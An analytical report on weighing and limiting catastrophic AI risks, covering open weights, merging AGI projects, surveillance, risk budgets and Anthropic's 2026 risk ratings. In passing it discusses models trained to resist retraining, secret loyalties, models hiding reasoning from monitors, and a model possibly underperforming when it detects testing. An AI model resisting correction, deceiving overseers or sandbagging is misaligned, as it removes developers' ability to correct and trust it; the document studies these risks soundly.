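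The case for publishing models depends largely on whether they would limit a powerful developer. If the developer keeps a better model for itself and owns far more computing power, last year's version may give the public little protection. Terrorists, however, need only a model good enough for one attack. Openness is easier to justify when defenders can also use the published model, for example to repair software before criminals break into it, and harder to justify when a defence such as a vaccine takes much longer to produce than the weapon.

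A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them secret. It can sell access through its own servers and still block users. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests requiring a leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit the leader's advantage without giving the weights to everyone, though each buyer would be another place they could be stolen from.

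### One frontier project or several

Forethought's paper is mainly about whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects into one. The best argument for merging is that rivals have a reason to cut corners on safety, and a single project has no Western rivals. Merging could also make theft harder. Suppose five projects each have a 5% chance a year of losing their weights to a thief. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is

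$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

A merged project would reduce the risk of theft as long as its own chance of theft was below 23%. It could probably also draw on the government's best security.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt these benefits. A government could regulate the race between companies and require strong security from all of them. Companies also sometimes compete to appear safer, or look for faults in each other's systems. A merged project would be a more tempting target and, if large enough, could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects did. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, so a race between companies could become a more intense race between countries.

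The strongest argument against merging is that it would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Rival developers have the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. Competition also forces them to sell their best models, whereas a merged project could keep its best models for itself. Its leaders might give the models secret loyalties to one person, and few outsiders would be able to tell. The project would probably also work very closely with the government. Laws could limit its power, but Forethought points out that a government can repeal a law more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

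Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good. This is partly because it puts the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts that probability much higher, and who also thinks merging would slow the race overall, could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour merging. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided post against concentrated power, also treats the difficulty of coordinating many developers on safety as a major worry.

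The details may matter more than the number of projects. In one version that Forethought describes, a central project would train and test the basic models, and private companies would adapt them and compete to sell them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the possibility of the first AGI project leading to a world government makes it more desirable for a coalition of democracies to run the project under a temporary agreement. A merger without such limits is almost a different proposal, and a single estimate covering both versions will have too wide a range to be much help in deciding.

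### Surveillance to prevent a catastrophic attack

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would, by default, devastate the civilisation that discovers it, such as a cheap way for one person to start a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom argues that general protection against such technologies requires two abilities the world lacks: to reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, and to solve the worst coordination problems between states.

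He calls this a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. When the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell asked him about it, he said that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The argument for surveillance is strongest if a single successful attack would destroy civilisation. Punishing the attacker afterwards would then be useless, and stopping 99% of attackers might only postpone the disaster.

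The strongest objection is that the same system could make repression permanent. A government that can detect every terrorist plot can also detect every meeting of its opponents, so citizens might never be able to remove it. *Managing risks the right way*, an opinion piece in Korea JoongAng Daily, warns that governments could abuse such information later even if they don't now.

Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, describe a second problem. Policies that make officials less likely to miss a real attack usually make them more likely to act against an imaginary one. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning a catastrophic attack, and a surveillance system detects 99% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 990 plotters and 8 million innocent people, or about 8,000 innocent people per plotter. Police could investigate further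 before arresting anyone, but Stern and Wiener stress that terrorists would also adapt. Plotters might learn to avoid the behaviour the system flags.

The risk of repression worth accepting depends heavily on how bad the attack would be. In the example portfolio, ending biological misuse completely would prevent 2,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose a decision-maker considers a lasting worldwide dictatorship a tenth as bad as the death of everyone, or as bad as 800 million deaths. Surveillance that did end misuse would then do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of such a dictatorship by more than one in 400,000. If the attack would kill 4 billion people instead of 1 million, at the same probability, the break-even point would be one in 100.

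So biological misuse as the portfolio describes it gives little reason to watch everyone, though a true black ball could give a strong one. Before accepting such surveillance, a government should find out whether narrower measures would work. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder to build a pathogen without recording what everybody else says and does.

### A table of measures by pathways

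Stern and Wiener urge governments to assess the "full portfolio of risks" that a counterterrorism measure would reduce or increase. An AI developer can do the same with a table in which each row is a measure and each column is a pathway:

1. Give each version of a measure its own row, and include a row for doing nothing new.
2. Give each pathway a column, including pathways that none of the measures aims at.
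3. In each cell, enter the expected change in the probability and a range. If the evidence supports only a direction, enter the direction. If it doesn't support even that, leave the cell blank.
4. Look for measures, or combinations of measures, that make no pathway worse.
5. Cross out any option that another option beats on some pathways and at least equals on all the others.
6. Choose among the rest, and state how much weight each pathway received.

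Here is such a table for the example portfolio. It omits the cyberattack for brevity and adds a column for a seizure of power by people who control AI, which the portfolio leaves out.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist retraining | −50% (−60% to −30%) | +20% (0 to +50%) | Likely to fall |
| Train the model to follow instructions more exactly | +20% (0 to +50%) | −20% (−40% to 0) | Likely to rise |
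| Allow only vetted users to use the strongest models | −30% (−50% to −10%) | No change | May rise |
| Protect the weights better against theft | −20% (−40% to −5%) | −10% (−20% to 0) | No change |

The percentages are proportional changes, so a change of −50% reduces the risk of biological misuse from 0.2% a year to 0.1%. Better protection of the weights is the only measure that raises none of the listed risks. Vetting users would also seem harmless if the table left out the risk of a seizure of power, so a measure may look harmless only because the list of pathways is incomplete.

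Nobody can trace every indirect effect. Wiener suggests studying one further only when doing so could improve the decision enough to justify the expense and delay. He also notes that regulators can usually adopt a measure, watch what happens and revise it, but that this can't work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. Effects on the risk of loss of control therefore deserve more study in advance than effects that a developer could notice and reverse.

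### When the two totals disagree

Training the model to resist retraining, the first measure in the table, would make it harder for a thief to remove its refusals, but also harder for the developer to correct the model if something went wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the same tension, in which stable goals may prevent some kinds of misuse but could also cause an AI takeover.

At the central estimates, biological misuse falls from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, and loss of control rises from 0.1% to 0.12%. The chance that at least one of them happens is

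$$1 - (1 - 0.001)(1 - 0.0012) \approx 0.22\%$$

down from 0.30%. Expected deaths a year are

$$0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.0012 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 9{,}601{,}000$$

up from 8,002,000. The measure makes a catastrophe less likely and increases expected deaths by a fifth.

The totals lead to opposite conclusions because they weight the two pathways differently. The combined probability gives every catastrophe the same weight, whatever its size, so cutting the probability of misuse by 0.1 percentage points more than makes up for raising the probability of loss of control by 0.02 points. Expected deaths give a loss of control 8,000 times the weight of a biological attack, because it kills 8,000 times as many people. The measure prevents an expected 1,000 deaths a year from misuse and causes an expected 1.6 million from loss of control.

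A decision-maker therefore has to settle how much worse one catastrophe is than the other. Let $w$ be the number of times worse that loss of control is. For small probabilities, the measure is worthwhile if

$$\text{fall in misuse} > w \times \text{rise in loss of control}$$

On these figures, the measure lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills a million people by 0.1 points and raises the risk of one that kills everyone on Earth by 0.02 points. It is worthwhile only if $w$ is below 5, meaning that the второй catastrophe is less than five times as bad as the first. People can disagree about whether $w$ is 100, 8,000 or far more and still agree to reject the measure. The probability of any catastrophe is the right total for someone who only wants to know how often a disaster above some threshold will happen, but using it to choose between safeguards means setting $w$ at 1, which treats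 the two catastrophes as equally bad.

The ranges can also change the result. At the worst end of both ranges, the measure still reduces the combined probability slightly, to 0.29%, but expected deaths rise to 12 million. The starting probability of loss of control matters more. If it is above 0.5% a year, raising it by one fifth adds more than the 0.1 percentage points that the measure removes from misuse at the central estimate, so the combined probability rises too. With the log-uniform ranges used earlier and independent errors, the measure has about a 23% chance of making a catastrophe more likely.

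Supporters of the measure may doubt that it would increase loss of control at all. But if the measure is judged by expected deaths, even a one in 1,600 chance of the 20% rise, with no effect otherwise, would cancel out the benefit. Supporters could reply that the measure might instead reduce loss of control, for example by stopping a thief from giving the model dangerous goals. Both sides should therefore care more about the direction of this effect than about the exact reduction in misuse. The developer could start by testing whether a model that resists losing its refusals also resists harmless corrections.

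It should also compare the measure with the others in the table, separately and together. The following figures assume that the effects of combined measures multiply:

| Choice (all figures invented) | Chance of biological misuse or loss of control | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.30% | 8.0 million |
| Resistance to retraining | 0.22% | 9.6 million |
| More exact obedience | 0.32% | 6.4 million |
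| Vetted users | 0.24% | 8.0 million |
| Better protection of weights | 0.25% | 7.2 million |
| Vetted users and better protection | 0.20% | 7.2 million |
| Vetted users, better protection and more exact obedience | 0.21% | 5.8 million |

Vetting users and protecting the weights together do better on both totals than resistance to retraining, so a developer that can do both need not accept the extra risk of loss of control. On its own, more exact obedience makes misuse worse, but adding it to vetting and weight protection leaves both misuse and loss of control below their present levels. A measure that looks unacceptable alone can be worth adopting with another that offsets its side effect, much as moving children to the back seat made airbags safer.

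Choosing between the last two rows is harder. If only loss of control and biological misuse counted, adding obedience would be better for anyone who thinks the first is at least 1.25 times as bad as the second. But obedience would also make a seizure of power more likely, and the table has no number for that. If a lasting dictatorship again counts as 800 million deaths, the 1.44 million expected deaths that obedience prevents each year would outweigh this added risk only if the yearly chance of such a dictatorship rose by less than about 0.18 percentage points.

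## Setting limits and dividing effort between pathways

Even the best available safeguards can leave a developer with more risk than it should take, so it also needs a risk limit. A developer that manages more than one pathway can set this limit in several ways.

### Separate limits, one budget or continual reduction

The simplest method gives each pathway its own limit. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly probability of 0.22% for biological misuse and 0.11% for loss of control. The example portfolio passes, at 0.2% and 0.1%, and each safety team can check its own number independently. But this method doesn't cap the total risk, because each pathway added to the list gets its own limit.

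The alternative is to set one limit for all pathways combined. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk from AI systems that society will accept. They prefer to state it as probability times severity over a period, such as a maximum chance per year of a given financial loss. A developer then turns the tolerance into paired measurements of how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work. If the model exceeds a certain score on a hacking test, for instance, the safeguards have to block a certain share of attacks. With several pathways, the developer also has to divide the tolerance among them, because a team that builds filters can't work to a limit on the total risk.

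According to Koessler and colleagues, US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the others would have failed under the old rules and would pass under the new one.

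The next table applies separate limits and overall budgets to two measures from the earlier comparison of safeguards. Each budget equals the sum of the two separate limits, so none of the three rules is looser in total.

| Choice (all figures invented) | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Separate limits of 0.22% and 0.11% | Combined probability up to 0.33% | Up to 8.8 million expected deaths |
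|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.20% | 0.10% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Resistance to retraining | 0.10% | 0.12% | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| More exact obedience | 0.24% | 0.08% | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

Separate limits forbid both measures, although one cuts the combined probability by about a quarter and the other prevents 1.6 million expected deaths a year. The limits protect people from having their safety traded for someone else's, but they also block some good trades.

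An overall budget allows some very bad trades between pathways. Under the budget for expected deaths, a developer that cut loss of control from 0.1% to 0.0875% could let biological misuse rise from 0.2% to a near certainty, with a million deaths every year. Under the budget for probability, a developer that halved biological misuse could let loss of control double, which would add 8 million expected deaths. A regulator can prevent both trades by setting one budget for the total and a looser ceiling on each pathway.

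British safety law instead requires firms to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. According to Koessler and colleagues, this usually means reducing risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. ALARP often applies between two fixed limits. In the UK nuclear industry, the upper limit is the one in 10,000 a year mentioned earlier, and a member of the public's yearly risk of death is "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million. Supporters say that ALARP keeps firms working on safety after they have met the upper limit. Critics say that it is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

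Suppose preventing a death is again worth $10 million, and a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it is more than ten times the benefit. Halving the risk from biological misuse would prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year, worth $10 billion, so a developer would have to do it unless it cost more than $100 billion a year. Halving the risk from loss of control would prevent 4 million expected deaths a year, so the limit would be $400 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. ALARP would therefore set no point at which a developer could stop spending on loss of control, and it would not help the developer divide a budget too small for everything.

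When reducing risk from one pathway raises it in another, ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) works only if the assessor weighs the added harm against the benefit. Resistance to retraining would then fail the test because it adds far more expected deaths from loss of control than it prevents from misuse, whereas an assessor who looked only at misuse would require it.

### Why limits tighten as the death toll rises

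In the example portfolio, the average person's yearly risk of dying from biological misuse is one in 4 million. That risk is broadly acceptable under the UK nuclear standard for individuals, even though the event would kill a million people. Many regulators therefore add a societal limit on the chance that a single event kills many people.

Some of these limits fall faster than the death toll rises. In the Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite, the yearly probability of an accident that kills $10 \times N$ people may not exceed

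$$\frac{10^{-5}}{N^2}$$

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly probability allowed | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

The Dutch rule requires an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times as rare. If the rule treated all expected deaths alike, the accident would only have to be ten times as rare, and the last column would stay constant. The rule can therefore reject the option with fewer expected deaths. A plant with a one in 100 million chance of killing 1,000 people fails, while a plant with a one in 100,000 chance of killing 10 people passes, even though its expected deaths are ten times as high. Keeney showed that this kind of aversion to catastrophe conflicts with a preference for equal risk.

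An AI regulator could not simply extend this curve to the largest catastrophes. At 8 billion deaths, the limit would be a yearly probability of about one in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros), and nobody could show that any activity met it. For extinction, a regulator would have to set the limit at the smallest probability that evidence could support, or prohibit the activity until better evidence existed.

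Borrowing a limit from another industry also leaves a lot of choice. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the highest acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The looser figure comes from British limits on transporting dangerous substances, and the stricter one from Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. A developer free to pick its own precedent could choose a limit 100,000 times looser than the one a critic would pick.

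### The judgements behind a number

Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. They identify three trade-offs that anyone doing this analysis has to settle.

One way to set a limit is to decide how much harm a benefit can justify. Maritime regulators calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery. It also reflects what customers pay, which is weak evidence of how the people exposed to the risk would fare.

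Another question is whether a limit should be looser where safety is expensive. If it is, loss of control could end up with a high limit just because nobody knows a cheap way to reduce it. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the most consequential risks, so the main thing they can vary is how capable they make their models. A fixed limit would then require them to hold back capabilities, while one that loosened with the cost of safeguards would let them carry on.

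The remaining trade-off is between false alarms and missed dangers. A stricter limit leaves a margin for error but will sometimes stop a system that was safe. Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, but they warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. In the example portfolio, the estimated chance of loss of control ranges from 0.005% to 2% a year. A limit of 0.01%, the nuclear figure of one in 10,000, falls inside that range, so a regulator would also need a rule for which point in the range must meet the limit.

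The scope of a limit needs as much care as its level. A limit on the harm expected within 12 months fits a company's business cycle, but could leave out harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to build. If a limit covers only what a model adds to existing danger, someone has to decide whether existing danger includes the systems that rivals are about to release. Koessler and colleagues point out that if it does, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

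They conclude that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a strict rule that a model may be released only if its estimated risk is below the limit. For now, they want developers to use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers would then base most decisions on those thresholds, because tests of ability are more reliable than risk estimates. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that nobody estimates the overall risk directly.

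### What developers have committed to

Few developers have stated how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from Campos and colleagues. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, where 25% means that a framework addresses a point partially and with limited information. Many of the companies' thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

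Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% in the part of the grading that includes risk tolerance, the lowest of the four parts. Companies could fix many of the other gaps by adopting each other's practices, but they have much less to learn from each other about risk tolerance.

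Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. For loss of control, the graders looked for safeguards, but companies mostly described open research directions. A company that set a numerical limit for loss of control today would have little evidence that it was meeting that limit.

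The grades are based on what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They also call for some caution because SaferAI, which did the grading, developed the standard behind the criteria and helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 policy that it has since replaced. These limitations do little to explain why every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance.

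### A common minimum for all developers

If each company sets its own threshold, a cautious one can lose business to a rival with a looser rule. Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds at which every developer would have to add safeguards, though any developer could act sooner. They try to find one threshold each for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

The comparison between the two kinds of misuse starts from expected harm. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by additional expected harm, while OpenAI defines its own by what a model can do, so an outsider needs a common unit to compare them. Expected harm also depends on how a developer releases a model, which can range from publishing the weights to giving access only to vetted customers.

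**Cyberattacks.** The proposed cyber limit comes from a test in which a model must complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No model released before 2026 had finished it. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues set the minimum at the point where models go from never finishing to sometimes finishing. They fix the computing effort at 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, because models get further when they can use more tokens.

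Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the standard method they name, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run can still decide it. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30, so which models count as dangerous depends heavily on the number of attempts. They do want testers to fix that number in advance.

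They also estimate that cybercrime would cause an extra $67.9 billion of damage a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Keeping that below $1 billion, a figure they take from California's SB 53, would require cutting criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public release. They acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and they leave out any help that AI gives to defenders. The $1 billion benchmark is also an imperfect match, because the law applies it to a single incident and they apply it to a whole year.

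Outsiders can check whether a model has completed an attack, which is a better reason for setting the limit at the first completed attack than these damage estimates. The limit isn't based on the estimates and couldn't be, because in the same calculation a publicly available model that never finishes the test still adds about $49.9 billion of damage, mostly through phishing and other low-skill crime. Taking the dollar figures literally would mean setting the limit at a much lower level of ability.

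**Automated AI research.** Automated research has no route to harm of its own and no precedent, which is why Anterola and colleagues measure the rate of progress here and not expected harm. To set the limit, they looked for a rule that the companies' existing thresholds already imply. Anthropic's refers to twice the normal rate of progress, which they read as lasting a year, and OpenAI's to five times the rate of 2024 for "several months". If that means three months, the two amount to the same extra progress:

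$$(2-1)\times 12 = (5-1)\times 3 = 12 \text{ months}$$

They propose the faster version as the limit, which is progress at five times the trend for at least three months, measured on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models rose from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, so progress stayed under the limit.

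The rule would miss a company whose progress ran at four times the trend for a whole year, even though the company would gain 36 months of extra progress, three times the amount that the limit represents. A limit on accumulated extra progress would catch this. The rule also detects a speed-up only after it has happened and can't show that AI caused it, although Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress would justify more caution whatever the cause.

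They decline to give a number for biological weapons. For cyberattacks, they can check every term in their expected-harm formula against records. But there have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed a success, and the death toll is hypothetical, so no later event can correct a wrong estimate.

Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Models have reached the top of the scale on written questions about planning an attack, but an attacker also needs materials and practical laboratory skill, and more knowledge may make little difference if those are still the obstacle. Anthropic's trials with experts cover more of the process. They found that Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, where Anthropic had set a factor of 2 in advance as a warning sign. The assessors then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.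 The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so Anterola and colleagues can't tell a real change from noise. A model might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

They do describe a limit that could be set once experts have estimated AI's effect on each stage. It would apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success in the worst tenth of simulated cases and the increase came from the practical stages that now hold attackers back.

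Of the three pathways in the example portfolio, the cyberattack causes the fewest expected deaths, and it is the only one for which this work produces a direct limit. The proposal for automated research covers loss of control only indirectly, if at all.

### Dividing ten units of effort

Even after a limit rules out some actions, a developer has to divide its effort among those still allowed. Suppose it has ten units of effort to divide between reducing the risks of biological misuse and loss of control. Putting $x$ units into misuse multiplies its yearly probability of 0.2% by $e^{-0.3x}$, and putting $y$ units into loss of control multiplies its yearly probability of 0.1% by $e^{-0.1y}$. Each unit then removes about 26% of the remaining misuse risk or about 10% of the remaining loss-of-control risk. These rates are also invented.

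If loss of control is $w$ times as bad as biological misuse, the developer should choose $x$ to minimise

$$0.2\,e^{-0.3x} + w \times 0.1\,e^{-0.1(10-x)}$$

The best division is the one at which a little more effort would reduce the weighted risk by the same amount on either pathway:

$$0.06\,e^{-0.3x} = w \times 0.01\,e^{-0.1(10-x)}$$

Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = 2.5\left(1 + \ln\frac{6}{w}\right)$$

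and if the answer is below zero, misuse gets nothing.

| Weight on loss of control (all figures invented) | Units for misuse | Units for loss of control | Misuse left | Loss of control left | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.025% | 0.074% | 5.9 million |
| 10 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 0.139% | 0.042% | 3.3 million |
| 8,000 (by deaths) | 0 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.037% | 2.9 million |

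When the two kinds of catastrophe are weighted equally, misuse gets most of the effort because it is more likely and easier to reduce. The first unit of effort on misuse lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.052 percentage points, compared with 0.0095 for the first unit on loss of control. Those same units prevent about 520 expected deaths from misuse and 760,000 from loss of control.

Misuse gets nothing once loss of control is more than about 16 times as bad. The developer can therefore divide this budget without settling whether the right weight is 100 or 8,000, but does need to settle whether it is 1 or 10. The division also changes if the developer uses the mean probabilities worked out earlier, 0.22% and 0.33%, instead of the central estimates. Misuse's share at equal weights then drops from 7 units to about 4.2.

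Limits can override these answers. Suppose a regulator requires the risk of biological misuse to be no higher than 0.15% a year. A developer that divides its effort by expected deaths would have to move almost one unit from loss of control to misuse. This would prevent 500 expected deaths from misuse but allow about 296,000 more from loss of control, so the limit does harm if judged by expected deaths alone. A regulator could still defend it, because the people exposed to a biological attack have a claim to protection that shouldn't disappear when there is a larger danger elsewhere, and because the 296,000 figure depends on a much less certain estimate.

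Sometimes no division of effort can meet a limit. Reducing the risk of loss of control to one in 10,000 a year would take about 23 units, and the developer has ten. If the limit were set at that level, the developer would have to find more money or a better method, or not proceed.

### Spreading effort as a hedge

The formula assumes the weights, probabilities and rates of progress are known. These are mostly guesses, so many people would want to put some effort into each pathway in case the guesses are wrong. Whether that is sensible depends on which guess they doubt.

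Take doubt about the weights. Suppose half of a company's board wants to count every catastrophe equally and the other half wants to count deaths. Each plan can be scored by how much of the greatest possible improvement it achieves on each view:

| Units for misuse and loss of control (all figures invented) | Share of the best possible fall in combined probability | Share of the best possible fall in expected deaths |
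|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 100% | 41% |
| 5 and 5 | 97% | 62% |
| 3 and 7 | 84% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 8.8 | 59% | 92% |
| 0 and 10 | 31% | 100% |

Dividing ten units of effort into three for misuse and seven for loss of control gives each side at least 80% of what it wants, whereas each side's favourite plan gives the other less than half. This is because the first units devoted to a pathway do the most good, so taking the last few away does little harm.

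A member who is sure that deaths are the right measure has no reason to be satisfied with 80%, because the compromise allows about a million more expected deaths a year than spending everything on loss of control. The result also depends on which views are included. If a third group cared only about cyberattacks, the same method would move money to preventing them, so the board needs to decide which views are credible before it compromises.

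Doubt about whether the work will succeed is a weaker reason to spread effort across pathways. If research on loss of control achieves nothing, three units of effort spent on misuse would still prevent about 1,200 expected deaths a year. But if the research works, moving those three units away from it would lead to about a million more expected deaths a year. For someone trying to minimize expected deaths, spreading effort this way is worthwhile only if the research has less than about a one in 870 chance of working.

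With equal weights, by contrast, the rate of progress matters a lot. If each unit removed only 2% of the remaining risk of loss of control, all ten units should go to misuse. A developer using equal weights could therefore gain from measuring how fast that risk falls in a small project before it commits the rest of the money.

Spreading effort within a pathway is often easier to justify. Suppose there are two approaches to loss of control, each with a 50% chance of working, and an approach that works has the effect described above. Putting all ten units into one leaves 5.5 million expected deaths a year. Putting five into each leaves 5.2 million, and the chance that the whole effort fails drops from 50% to 25%. The split is therefore better even for someone who cares only about expected deaths.

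That gain depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. If both rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal its plans, and models learn to hide them, both could fail together. The average would then go back to 5.5 million and the chance of complete failure to 50%. Before splitting the money, the developer should write down the main assumption behind each approach and check that the two aren't the same.

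## Turning separate ratings into a decision to proceed or stop

Limits and budgets cover a whole programme, but a developer also has to decide about particular models: whether to go on training one, let its own staff use it or sell it to the public. Anthropic has published the fullest account of how it decides. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and people inside the company deal with it in this order:

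1. Staff experts rate the risk from each pathway that remains after safeguards.
2. They give an overall assessment of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.
3. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and outside experts usually comment too.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what to do about development and release.
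5. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

### The ratings of February and August 2026

Anthropic rated four pathways in February. By August it had merged the two kinds of weapon into one, and Mowshowitz gives the new ratings in his review:

| Pathway | February | August | What lay behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Low | More uncertainty, after cybersecurity incidents |
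| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Faster research, and tests that no longer register progress |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible, for all weapons | Partly relabelling |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Rated with the row above | Merged |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July, and three of those revisions changed the definition of a threshold. Mowshowitz also reports that the August chapter on weapons reclassifies the February risk from "very low" to "low", so part of the apparent rise is a correction to the earlier rating.

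**Sabotage.** In April, between the two reports, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than before. In August, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less sure of them.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out how Anthropic built that rating. It splits misalignment into several kinds and treats the risk from each as a product:

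$$\text{risk} = \sum_k p_k \times h_k \times u_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, $h_k$ is the harm it would cause and $u_k$ is the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent. The ratings for each part are words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
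| Unknown, in most situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low (chance and harm rated together) | – | Low |

Ratings of "high", "low" and "low" can't be multiplied together, but giving each step its own rating helps a critic find the one to dispute. Much of the argument depends on a single claim, that models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehaviour from the people and systems watching them. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

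Doubt about one claim can justify a higher rating. In a hypothetical case, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false. The overall chance is then 0.03% with 99% confidence in the claim and 0.11% with 95% confidence. The estimated risk nearly quadruples even though nobody has found a model hiding anything, and more than nine tenths of the higher figure comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong.

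Raising a rating because of uncertainty alone is therefore sound if Anthropic means its ratings as averages over what might be true, but it then has to treat every pathway the same way. Novel weapons already carried "substantial uncertainty" in February, and a reader can't tell whether the "low" rating already allowed for it.

**Automated research.** Both the evidence and the confidence changed here. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, and that AI has made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz describes an internal test in which models must find the cause of problems that staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%.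 Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer capture improvements in models' capabilities. A test that every new model passes can't show how far a model is from the next threshold.

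Anthropic put numbers on part of the weapons pathway, the development and use of a novel weapon much worse than COVID-19. As Mowshowitz reports them, a given threat actor has a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, an attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of being used in a decade. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 per actor. Anthropic treats one in 50 per decade as a high estimate for the whole world and cites others as low as one in 20,000. Ten such actors would produce this same range.

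The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so it is as wide as the invented range for loss of control in the example portfolio, yet the single phrase "low but not negligible" covers all of it. Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low.

### From four ratings to one verdict

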